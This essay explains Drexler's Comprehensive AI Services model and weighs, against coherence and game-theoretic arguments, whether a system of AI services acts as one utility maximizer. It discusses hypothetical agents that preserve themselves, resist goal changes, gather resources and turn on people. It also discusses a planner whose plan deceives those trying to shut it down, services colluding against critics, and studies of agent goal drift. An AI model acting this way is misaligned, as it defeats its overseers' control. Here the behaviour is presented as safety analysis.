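# Drexler's claim that a system of AI services is not a utility maximizer

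## The single-agent picture of superintelligence and the AI-services alternative

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is Eric Drexler's model of very advanced artificial intelligence, set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In this model, general intelligence belongs to a large collection of AI systems that each perform a limited task, and many of those tasks involve building more systems. Drexler proposed the model as an alternative to an older picture, in which a superintelligence (a machine that outdoes people at practically every intellectual activity) is a single agent pursuing its own goals.

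Drexler is an American engineer who became known in the 1980s for a book on molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build machines and materials atom by atom. He wrote the CAIS material largely in response to arguments among AI safety researchers, and released it as a series of Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, published the documents as a technical report in 2019.

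### One agent with one utility function

The single-agent picture goes back at least to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

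Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the web forum LessWrong, later did most to work out how such a machine might behave. Neither expected it to have a human personality. Yudkowsky made fun of pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, because they assume that an alien would be attracted to the same things as the human artist. Bostrom (2012) quoted the passage in *The Superintelligent Will* to warn against reading human drives into machines. Both kept a more abstract model of human behavior, in which an agent has beliefs about what its actions will lead to and preferences among the results, and picks the action that does best by those preferences. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* develops this picture at length, and parts of Drexler's report respond directly to the book.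 In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler said the picture caught on because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so people abstracted very heavily from the one kind of intelligent system they knew, themselves.

The abstraction has a precise mathematical form. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Since an action seldom has one certain result, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

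EU(L) = p₁ · u(O₁) + p₂ · u(O₂) + … + pₙ · u(Oₙ)

L is a "lottery", decision theorists' term for an option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. The O's are the outcomes, the p's are their probabilities, which sum to 1, and EU is the expected utility. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *expected utility*, a rational decision maker takes the action with the greatest expected utility. A system that always does so is an expected-utility maximizer.

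That looks like a strong assumption about how anyone chooses. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that it follows from four conditions on preferences, none of which mentions utilities or sums:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, also ranks C at least as high as A.
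- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B for certain.
- Independence: an agent that ranks B at least as high as A still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third prize, C, into both.

According to the VNM theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

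An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how preferences can be turned into numerical utilities. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find out how far apart the three are, we offer the traveller a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a ticket that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

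We can use Bangkok's utility of 0.75 to work out other choices. A ticket with a 60 percent chance of Cardiff and a 40 percent chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.6, so the traveller should keep Bangkok. A ticket with even chances of Cardiff and Bangkok has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, so the traveller should give up Bangkok for it. If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have a utility of 4 and the two tickets would have 3.4 and 4.5, in the same order as before.

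The traveller need not do any of this arithmetic. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function fitting the choices exists, but the chooser need not have that function in mind. Not everyone agrees that rationality requires the axioms. Many people make choices that violate independence without seeming foolish, and completeness is doubtful when the options have little in common, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. Defenders often reply with a coherence argument, which holds that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will lose something by its own standards.

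### Final goals and the means to them

The axioms leave open what the utility function is about. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, this is also open for superintelligent agents, because an agent could pair almost any final goal with almost any degree of intelligence. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which can serve any end. A superintelligent agent's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate decimals of pi forever. He allows for some exceptions, such as a very simple system, which may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which combinations are possible, not how easily engineers could install a goal of their choosing.

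Bostrom thinks a good deal of such an agent's behaviour is predictable even if its final goal could be anything, because certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis and credits the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who wrote of "basic drives" in AI systems.

If the agent that calculates pi gains utility from every further digit, it has a reason to preserve itself, because it will produce more digits in future if it still exists. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it will produce more digits if it keeps that goal. Greater intelligence would help it find faster methods, better technology would give it faster machines, and more matter and energy would let it build more machines. The agent therefore has a reason to pursue all five of Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals,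 even if it values none of them for its own sake: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

This reasoning depends largely on how broad the goal is and how far it extends in time. Bostrom derives self-preservation for an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future", since an agent with nothing left to accomplish tomorrow gains nothing by surviving until then. A goal with no upper limit, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, also gives the agent a reason never to stop, because there is always another digit to calculate.

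An expected-utility maximizer can pursue even a modest-sounding goal without limit. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that must make 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them, the chance of a fault in the batch is one in a thousand, and another inspection would find and repair nine out of ten such faults. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, the inspection raises expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999. The gain is tiny, but if no other available action offers more, the agent will keep inspecting and will gather whatever resources this requires.

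People could get in the agent's way by threatening to switch it off, and they are themselves made of matter it could use. An agent whose goal was to calculate digits of pi could cooperate with people for years, then turn on them as soon as it expected this to yield more digits. However, Bostrom says that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks easy ways to do it, and that rivals of similar power complicate the calculation in ways nobody fully understands. He worries most about an agent that becomes superintelligent first and meets no serious opposition. Such an agent would gain a great deal from improving its own intelligence.

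### Services, and services that develop them

Drexler starts from the observation that today's AI systems are products of research and development and perform tasks for somebody. He uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver bounded results, using bounded resources, in a bounded time.

Machine translation is Drexler's standard example. The system takes in a sentence or a whole book, produces the text in another language, and is then finished. To a programmer, it is a function from one string of characters to another. There is no obvious limit to the knowledge that can go into the task. Translating a chemistry textbook well takes some chemistry, and translating a novel well takes history and an understanding of why people behave as they do. A translation system could draw on more knowledge of the world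 than any human has and still only translate. In the London talk, Drexler said that such a system would operate at a superintelligent level and that he did not think it was an agent.

Drexler's model includes agents. He calls a self-driving car an agent because it plans and acts in the world, and the service it provides has a journey as its task. He reserves the term "AGI agent" (for artificial general intelligence) for the integrated, generally capable, self-improving system of the older, single-agent picture.

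New services come out of research and development, and Drexler argues that machines can take over this work. If advances in AI will gradually allow the automation of every human task, they will also allow the automation of the AI research tasks that people still do. Some of this automation had already begun when he was writing. By 2017, researchers had used reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by trial and reward, to discover neural network designs and training algorithms that outperformed existing ones, although people still had to define the range of options to search.

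Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres, and none exists. Under CAIS, a consulting service would discuss the request with the staff and ask about anything unclear. Design services would propose several ways to meet it, using a model that predicts which results people would approve of or object to. Other services would build the candidates, look for faults in them and test the best one before delivery. After that, services would monitor the scheduler, handle user complaints and make upgrades. The scheduler itself would be a stable piece of software with no ability to develop anything, and the services that built it would have finished the job without needing to modify themselves.

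The same process can apply to the tools of AI research. When a better training algorithm is added to the shared set of tools, the next round of development uses it, and progress speeds up. This is Good's feedback loop, but it runs through a field of loosely connected technical tasks rather than inside one machine that rewrites itself, as in the older picture.

Whether a collection like this counts as generally intelligent depends on whether "intelligent" refers to learning or to performance. Drexler points out that we call a child intelligent for being able to learn and an expert intelligent for being able to perform. Good's and Bostrom's definitions are both about performance. The two abilities are hard to separate in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then deploying copies that learn nothing further.

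Drexler argues that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. When an AI system exists to be useful to someone, its capabilities are services it could provide. A pool of services that can develop whatever new service people ask for therefore has this ability. Drexler (2019) wrote on a slide for a workshop in Puerto Rico, in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that the "C" (comprehensive) in CAIS does the work of the "G" (general) in AGI. For example, a translation service cannot schedule operating theatres, a scheduling service cannot translate, and a service that designs neural networks can do neither, but the pool containing them can produce a system for the next unfamiliar task.

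### The claim in dispute

On the same slides, Drexler called the model mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. He thinks AI development already follows this pattern, expects that it can continue to do so up to superintelligence, and recommends that it should. That forecast is separate from the logical claim that a system of services need not act as a single maximizer. One could accept the logical claim and still expect companies to build single maximizers because they work better or sell better.

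Drexler makes the logical claim in section 6 of his report, "A system of AI services is not equivalent to a utility maximizing agent". In its summary he disputes what he calls a common story, that any system composed of rational, high-level AI agents should, or perhaps must, count as one potentially powerful agent. He considers the case for this "extraordinarily weak". He grants that each service provider may well satisfy the VNM axioms but denies that the whole must therefore do so: "systems composed of rational agents need not maximize any utility function at all". He goes further about competing service providers, writing that systems composed of them "cannot usefully be regarded as unitary agents", much less as a single AGI agent that plans ahead and maximizes utility.

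## Drexler's argument that composed services need not act as one maximizer

Drexler makes the logical case in section 6 of his report and supports it in section 19, which deals with the limits of instrumental convergence. Put in order, the argument has four steps:

1. A service can satisfy the VNM axioms trivially, without having any broad or lasting goal.
2. A highly intelligent system can work on a bounded task, and a bounded task gives it no reason to preserve itself or gather resources.
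3. Rational agents that interact need not maximize any utility function as a group.
4. A client can deal with one service or with its competitor, which would make no sense if the whole set were a single agent.

### Satisfying the axioms is easy

An agent violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms only if it makes choices that fit no utility function. Drexler lists some agents that could never violate them: one that takes no actions, one that values all outcomes equally, and one that acts only once and so cannot contradict itself. He also includes systems that compute a fixed function, such as a translation system. More knowledge would improve its translations but would not give it new opportunities to be inconsistent.

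This is slightly too strong, because a fixed function can violate transitivity. One that picks the better of two destinations could consistently pick Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff. Translation avoids this problem because translating one sentence is not an alternative to translating another. The error barely affects Drexler's argument, since he grants that the individual services are rational in order to show how little follows from it. A system can satisfy all four axioms and still have no goals that extend past the end of its current task.

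### Bounded tasks

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is usually cited as a warning that a highly intelligent machine could have a worthless goal. Drexler uses it to argue that a superintelligent system could equally have a narrow goal, such as translating one particular sentence. Such a system has no use for extra computers and no reason to survive after finishing the translation. Bostrom wrote that his convergent instrumental goals serve "a wide range" of final goals. Drexler points out that a wide range is still limited, and he reads it as covering only goals of indefinite scope and duration.

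A goal can have a narrow subject and still fall in that range. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, talked about a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess. The machine could pursue this goal by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a very narrow subject, but "best possible" sets no limit on effort, whereas a goal such as "choose a good move within two minutes on this computer" does.

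The step therefore depends on limits to time and resources, and on the system pursuing the task within those limits. Drexler thinks developers can arrange this through training. If they penalize computation and side effects, training will tend to remove planning that does not help with the task, along with other waste. He compares this to a racing car, which cannot carry a load of passengers because its engineers cared only about speed.

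Developing a service is also a bounded task, and other services develop the services that do it. Drexler calls this regress "loopy, not infinite". The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, so it supports the claim that composed services need not act as one maximizer, but it does not show that training will produce such systems.

### A plan to cure cancer

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, objected that a bounded service can produce an unbounded plan. He raised this in the comments on AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's (2019) LessWrong summary of Drexler's report.

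A planning service asked for a plan to cure cancer might run for ten minutes on one server, produce the plan and stop, with no interest in its own future. But the plan could still include deceiving anyone who tries to shut down the laboratories. Dai asked why being bounded would prevent the service from producing such a plan, or even one that causes human extinction. A person who read the plan could reject it, but Dai was imagining a developer in a hurry who removes human review and has the planner write directly for machines.

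Shah replied that the convergent instrumental goals appear "one level up", as goals within the plan rather than goals of the service. He felt this made the problem easier, though he admitted he couldn't really say why. He suggested that the dangerous subgoals arise only if someone tells the planner to maximize an outcome, and that the client could instead ask it to interpret the request pragmatically. He also thought people would find it easier to spot and fix a problem in a plan than in an opaque agent. Shah is right that the danger lies in the plan, but his reply does not remove it, because a machine that faithfully carries out all forty pages of the plan will behave much like a maximizer even after the planner has stopped running.

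Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, gave Dai a different answer, saying that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to be safe. Section 28 of the report supports this reading. There Drexler discusses the same example, from a paper by Nate Soares, who worried that a system with this goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler would divide the work among systems that develop techniques, run experiments, model biological processes and assess competing proposals. Regulators, physicians and patients would keep their present roles, since he regards human oversight as part of the task.

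In a blog post, *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey (2019) wrote that a cure might take hours or months longer this way than with a single agent, because people would check each subtask and reject any that were too hard to evaluate. He expected most people to accept the delay, but found the example "close enough to be unsettling".

However, Shah pointed out that a plan maker still fits the definition of a service, so Drexler cannot answer Dai by appealing to that definition. After rereading the report, McCluskey concluded that Drexler does expect senior decision makers to have planning services capable of dangerously broad plans, and to restrict access to those services. Limiting computing time does not limit what a plan recommends, so somebody must also limit the contents of plans or check them before anything acts on them.

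In Drexler's later essay *The Resource Frame* (2026), planning systems produce "information artifacts, not commitments", people choose among the plans, and other systems carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources. Dai's hurried developer could still leave out the step where people choose.

### Systems that learn while they run

Drexler's typical service stops learning once its developers have trained it. Shah objected that this does not address the case that worries people, in which a system learns or plans while running. Even after training has stopped, a system with an external memory can write notes, read them back and follow a plan that played no part in its training. McCluskey similarly argued that software clearly has a narrow goal if it waits for a command, delivers a result and returns to its prior state, but that once it remembers things, it is hard to tell whether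 its goal is narrow.

Many agents now have this kind of memory. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), persistent memory is now standard in the agents that companies deploy. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a November 2026 article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes agents that automate tasks lasting days or weeks. *Springdrift* (2026) presents a system for running such agents and reports that one deployed for 23 days maintained continuity between sessions.

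Stored memories can change an agent's behavior. In the experiments in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories made every language model much worse at using software tools, while neutral memories had little effect compared with no memories. Agents can also drift during long tasks. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that many agents drift from their goals under pressure from their context, the text available to a model as it works. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models from ten organizations in long coding sessions. Some drifted substantially from their usual manner as assistants, and condensing the context did not reliably restore it.

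Shah was right that describing AI systems as learning nothing after training would leave out many of the systems people deploy. These agents' behavior can depend on what they stored in memory days earlier. But the experiments measured faulty tool calls, neglected goals and changes of manner, which are very different from an agent gathering resources for its own plan. Even a task that takes three weeks still ends. An agent whose goals shift with the contents of its memory would also be a poor maximizer, although its developers can no longer be sure that it is pursuing the task they gave it.

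### Rational services with a bad joint result

Drexler's argument about groups of services relies on game theory, the mathematics of how agents choose when the result depends on one another's choices. As a standard example, suppose translation services A and B compete for the same clients, and each must decide whether to keep or cut its price without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's utility first and B's second.

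| | B keeps its price | B cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its price** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cuts its price** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its price, A gets 5 by cutting its own and 3 by keeping it. If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 0 by keeping. A does better by cutting in either case, and so does B. So both cut and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had kept their prices. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

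Now suppose that a single agent ran both services and maximized a weighted sum of their utilities, with weight a on A's and weight b on B's. Neither weight is negative, and at least one is above zero. The agent would compare:

Both keep: 3a + 3b

Both cut: a + b

The difference is 2(a + b), which is always positive, so no such agent would have both services cut their prices, even though two rational services did so on their own. With both weights at 1, the agent would compare 6 with 2. If it cared only about A, it would still compare 3 with 1.

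Drexler adds that there is no canonical way to combine the utilities of different agents. The VNM theorem leaves the unit of each agent's utility open, so we can multiply all of A's numbers by ten without changing A's preferences. With both weights at 1, the original total is 6 (3 + 3) if both services keep their prices and 5 (5 + 0) if only A cuts. After the multiplication, the totals are 33 (30 + 3) and 50 (50 + 0), so the imaginary joint agent would switch to having A undercut B.

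The example rules out only a joint goal made by adding up the members' own goals with such weights. Any behavior fits some utility function, and one that assigned 1 to the pair of price cuts and 0 to everything else would fit what the services did. The example also depends on the services having separate interests and no way to make a binding agreement. If one company owned both, or if they could sign a contract, they could keep their prices unchanged and maximize the sum.

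Drexler says that, from a client's perspective, uncooperative interactions between AI services are "features, not bugs". He would use them deliberately, for example by having one system propose actions and a rival criticize them.

This works only if the rivals do not secretly cooperate, and Drexler argues in section 20 of the report that designers can prevent that. Collusion becomes harder as the number of parties grows, as their knowledge, roles and aims become more diverse, and when a single critic can expose the rest. It is harder still if each system handles one question with no memory of earlier ones, because it can't build trust with a partner or punish a betrayal. Agents with persistent memories lack this last protection, and services that run on copies of the same model lose some of the diversity. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler also argues that the structure of a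 system can make its results trustworthy even if some of its components are unreliable.

### Choosing which service to ask

Drexler's further objection to treating a set of services as one agent, which he calls "even more fundamental", is that someone who deals with several services can choose which of them to talk to. A hospital that gets an operating schedule from one service can ask a competing service to find faults in it. If we model the two services as a single agent, we leave out this second opinion, because the agent would be reviewing its own work.

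Drexler's point establishes that the two models have different structures, but not that the second opinion is independent, since services that can be consulted separately may still be connected, like two departments of one firm. Someone who expects the services to coordinate secretly could accept everything Drexler says here. The point therefore adds little unless his reasons for doubting collusion are sound.

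### Drift without a will

Even if no service seeks power, a whole economy of services might move in that direction. Drexler accepts this and calls such a movement a tropism, a term biologists use for a plant's growth toward light. In section 19, Drexler goes through the five convergent instrumental goals and finds a drift toward each:

- **Self-preservation:** Most services avoid destroying themselves, as a self-driving car does when it avoids a crash, though a missile is an exception. Software also escapes the scrapheap by staying useful.
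- **Goal-content integrity:** Software must go on doing what it is for, so there is a demand for security against tampering. The security services are largely separate from the software they protect, and they allow its owners to upgrade or replace it.
- **Cognitive enhancement:** AI research makes later systems more intelligent, mostly through bounded research tasks that have little to do with any particular application.
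- **Technological perfection:** Competition improves hardware and software through a great many loosely connected projects, each of which comes to an end.
- **Resource acquisition:** AI systems typically gain resources by providing something of value, but they can also do it by theft or fraud.

The participants in the world economy already pursue all five. Drexler thinks seeing a "superintelligent will" behind these drifts would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem, which may be a useful perspective but is not literally true. He warns against inferring from the drifts that the system would do everything else a willful agent would do.

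A tropism, or unplanned drift toward an outcome, is safer in one important way than an agent's deliberate pursuit of that outcome. No part of the system has a plan, so the system cannot wait for the right moment to turn on people, as Bostrom's pi-calculating agent could. If a regulator closes a fraudulent trading service, the other services have no common goal that would lead them to defend it, and laws or prices can change the incentives that produced the fraud.

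But a drift can do harm without a plan, and there is no single goal to correct or machine to switch off. People who profit from it may also defend it. *The Resource Frame* gives the example of social media algorithms, which were designed to keep people engaged and cause addiction and polarization by doing so. Drexler writes that such harms are "perhaps more insidious" than those of a rogue AI, because they come from success by measures that people chose. An economy of services could gradually take over resources and decisions in the same way, with each step satisfying some client. The absence of a will protects people from a sudden betrayal, but much less from a slow loss of control. There is little evidence for this beyond comparisons with the economy and social media.

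### Agents built from services

Drexler concedes that people could build a unitary AGI agent out of services. Because services can be fully general, some combination of them could reproduce any behavior of such an agent, and a pool of services that can develop whatever its clients request could also develop the agent. He is especially concerned about agents with open-ended goals. He describes a system with free access to the internet, trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall, then bring the price down by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

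An agent might also emerge without anyone intending it. Drexler notes that evolution produced powerful agents from less capable cognitive systems, including our own ancestors. He considers it circular to argue that a diffuse system would become an agent in order to pursue instrumental goals, because only an agent would reason that way. But selection doesn't require such reasoning. If services that keep their budgets and clients outlast the others, the surviving services could act more and more like agents.

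In section 14, Drexler writes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and he calls for research on how to design reliable services and on how agent-like behavior could emerge from them. He expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, so researchers would have experience with them before facing a powerful agent. That experience would prepare them only if the early failures resemble the later ones.

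These concessions do not contradict the logical claim. Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that his opponents must show that dangerous agency emerges in every sufficiently capable AI, while he need only show that some designs avoid it. So his claim could be true even if most of the systems people build turn into dangerous agents.

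## Do coherence arguments turn the whole system into a maximizer?

Even if a collection of services need not start out as one maximizer, it could face pressure to become one. The usual case for this is a coherence argument, most often illustrated with a money pump.

Suppose a purchasing service prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap it likes. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. The service accepts every offer and ends up with an apple and three cents less than it started with. The trader can repeat this until the service runs out of money.

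Yudkowsky thinks training removes such habits. Reinforcement learning scores a system on its later results, and a system that keeps returning to where it started scores worse than one that doesn't. He thinks evolution did much the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires.

A superintelligent system might stop throwing money away without further training. Rohin Shah set out this version of the argument in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) before attacking it. According to the argument, if people could see that the system was throwing money away, the system could see it too, so we should expect it to look to us like an expected-utility maximizer. The owners of a large collection of services would also want to stop such losses.

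### A utility function for any behavior

Shah accepts that a superintelligent system will look like an expected-utility maximizer, but denies that this tells us how it will behave. Take any system and any policy, meaning the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Let h be a history, the complete sequence of what the system observes and does, and define:

u(h) = 1 if the policy would produce h

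u(h) = 0 otherwise

No other policy can score higher, so the system maximizes u. The purchasing service gets the top score for trading from apple to cherry to banana to apple and losing three cents.

Shah's own version gives a point for each action that matches the policy, which can go wrong if histories differ in length. A policy that switches the system off at the third step earns 3 points. A system that refused to switch off would miss one point, but if the policy then kept it running for ten more steps, it would end up with 12. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out this problem. Scoring whole histories instead of individual actions avoids it.

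Shah's examples include a robot that twitches at random and an agent that always picks the option labeled "A". Both maximize some utility function, and there is no obvious way to exploit either. Neither gathers resources or resists being switched off.

The VNM theorem allows this because it leaves open what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are states of the world at a given moment, a service that values money makes a mistake when it pays to go from having an apple and a dollar to having an apple and 97 cents. If outcomes are histories, the service may have preferred the history in which it made that payment. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), by AI Impacts founder Katja Grace, gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler ends up back where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited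 them, because they wanted the trip.

Drexler's wording is therefore too strong. He wrote that systems of rational agents "need not maximize any utility function at all", but if histories count as outcomes, every system maximizes one. He can defend the weaker claim that a system of services need not maximize a broad utility function over future states of the world. He needs only this claim, because the argument for convergent instrumental goals depends on a broad goal of this kind.

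Shah's summary of Drexler's report applies the point to services, but its wording has a similar problem. Shah thinks each service can probably be modeled as VNM-rational, with a bounded utility function. He says that a system of such agents will not itself "look VNM rational", though by his own construction it could. In the same passage he treats VNM rationality, utility maximization and goal-directedness as a single connotation of "AGI agent", and his statement holds up if we read it as a claim about goal-directedness.

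In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez proposed telling real maximizers from trivial ones by calling a system goal-directed if modeling it as a maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. A short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts the twitching robot perfectly, while a program that modeled the whole world and a utility function would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program is easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code.

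This test suits Drexler's remark that competing service providers "cannot usefully be regarded as unitary agents". He would be wrong if we could predict an economy of services better from one overall goal than from its members' separate tasks and incentives. Shah objected that passing the test doesn't show that a system is dangerous, because many people best predict what their laptops will do by imagining that the laptops want something.

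### Pressure on systems that already have preferences

Grace thinks Shah's argument proves less than people suppose. A coherence argument can matter without ruling out any behavior, because it can show that some behaviors are more likely. She also thinks a system's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not just on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior.

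She imagines an assistant that offers $5 a week for a gym membership, agrees to pay $7 for one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the one it could have had for $5. Perhaps it wanted this sequence. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently from one decision to the next, it does worse by its own standards and has a reason to change.

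Grace expects an assistant like this to settle on one exchange rate between money and gym access, rather than start to value some exact sequence of purchases. It would then waste less and pursue its aims more effectively, much as a company achieves more under one chief executive than under three who keep reversing each other's decisions. So she thinks pressure toward coherence is usually also pressure toward goal-directedness. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

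*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021; main author Grace) lists four conditions for this pressure to change a system without outside help. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, expect a loss large enough to be worth addressing, want to become coherent because of that loss, and be able to alter its own preferences. One service might meet all four conditions. It is harder to see how a whole economy of services could, since nobody in it holds the economy's preferences or could revise them. A hospital can fix two services that keep undoing each other's work, but that makes only the hospital's own operations more consistent.

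Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Grace on LessWrong that nobody knows what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximizer internally. He noted that when Grace has to say what counts as a preference, she resorts to a tendency to act in certain ways, which raises Shah's problem again. He compared utility to the "health points" of a computer game. Health points are related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor would make little progress by trying to design an artificial liver that has as many health points as possible.

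Ngo's objection is weaker when someone else sets the standard of success. A user can see that $6 is too much for the worse membership whether or not the assistant has preferences, and can ask the developer to fix the mistake. AI services have clients who can do the same. But the clients' complaints would make each service more consistent at its assigned task without giving it a goal beyond that task.

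Shah told Grace that he accepted much of her argument about systems that already care about something. He doubted the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals at all, and gave the language model GPT-3 as an example of a capable system that may not care about anything. Grace agreed that the pressure probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, suggested changing "imply" to "entail" in the title of Shah's post, since people often use "imply" for something that is merely likely. LessWrong now lists the post with "entail" in the title.

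Years later, Yudkowsky commented on the post that the objection misses the point. He wrote that a system could in principle have an enormous preference for histories with circular trades, but reinforcement learning in almost any environment would eliminate that preference. Another commenter replied that this argument combines a claim that the system will care about outcomes with a claim about what a competent system that cares about outcomes will do. Training may be an excellent reason to believe the first claim, but that reason comes from how developers build AI, not from a coherence theorem.

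I think the reply is correct, but accepting it means conceding a good deal, because developers do train systems on outcomes. Drexler's claim depends on which outcomes they use. Training a system on translation should remove wasted steps from how it translates, but training it on a company's profits over a year rewards year-long plans.

Shah also later shifted toward expecting powerful systems to be goal-directed. When he wrote the post, he doubted that simply applying deep reinforcement learning would produce general intelligence. He came to think this more likely, though still not clear. In a review about a year after the post, he said people would probably build goal-directed agents, but that the VNM theorem was no reason to think so.

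### When a group is coherent

A money pump can work on a group even if it would work on none of the members. Suppose three purchasing services vote on each swap, with these rankings:

| Service | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Apple | Banana | Cherry |
| B | Banana | Cherry | Apple |
| C | Cherry | Apple | Banana |

Each service has consistent preferences, but the group prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each by two votes to one. It will therefore pay three cents for a series of trades that leaves it with the apple it started with. This supports Drexler's claim that rational parts can form a whole that isn't rational, but it also gives the services a reason to change how they decide as a group.

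The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what a coherent group must look like. He assumed that each member satisfies the VNM axioms, that the group's preferences also satisfy them, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, we can choose weights that are not negative. Harsanyi assumed that the group's preferences satisfy the axioms, so his theorem does not show that a group will become a maximizer. But there is an argument that the members would benefit if it did.

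Suppose services A and B must divide two jobs. The first is worth 3 to A or 2 to B, and the second is worth 2 to A or 3 to B. If B gets the first job and A gets the second, each has 2. If they swap, each has 3. No fixed weights on their gains could justify the original division, because giving the first job to B means counting B's gains at least one and a half times as heavily as A's, and giving the second to A means the reverse. More generally, if a system's members can use lotteries, any arrangement in which no member can gain without another losing maximizes some weighted sum of their gains.

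So a group of services that made every mutually beneficial deal would act like a single maximizer. But someone has to notice each deal, and the parties have to be able to enforce it. The two services in the earlier price-cutting example could not enforce a deal, so they ended up with a result that both disliked. Their clients would be glad they couldn't, because an agreement to keep prices high is collusion. Part of the pressure on a group to become coherent is therefore pressure to collude, which Drexler wants designers to prevent.

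A group can also be impossible to exploit without having a single utility function. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, showed this in *Why Subagents?* (2019) with a committee that accepts a trade only if it makes at least one member better off and none worse off. Suppose the committee has two members, one who prefers apples to bananas and one who prefers bananas to apples. It will refuse to trade an apple for a banana or a banana for an apple.

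Adding a penny shows that the committee isn't indifferent between the two fruits. Both members like money, so the committee prefers an apple and a penny to an apple alone. If it were indifferent between an apple and a banana, it would trade its banana for an apple and a penny. It refuses, because the banana lover objects. No utility function over fruit and money fits these choices. But nobody can use the committee as a money pump, taking it through a series of trades that leaves it with the same fruit and less money. Every trade it accepts raises the sum of its members' utilities, and such a series would have to lower that sum.

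Wentworth's committee violates completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. It shows that without completeness, avoiding sure losses does not force a group to have one utility function. Elliott Thornley and a co-author who posts as Dan H argue in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem proves that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk following a strategy that is worse than another available one.

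Wentworth later became less confident that such committees would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members often have a reason to commit in advance to a deal that fills the gaps in their joint preferences. The banana lover might give way on one trade in return for a concession on another. Like the swap of jobs, this bargain depends on whether the members can make binding agreements. Some services in a large economy surely could, especially if they belong to one company, but I see no reason to expect that all of them would.

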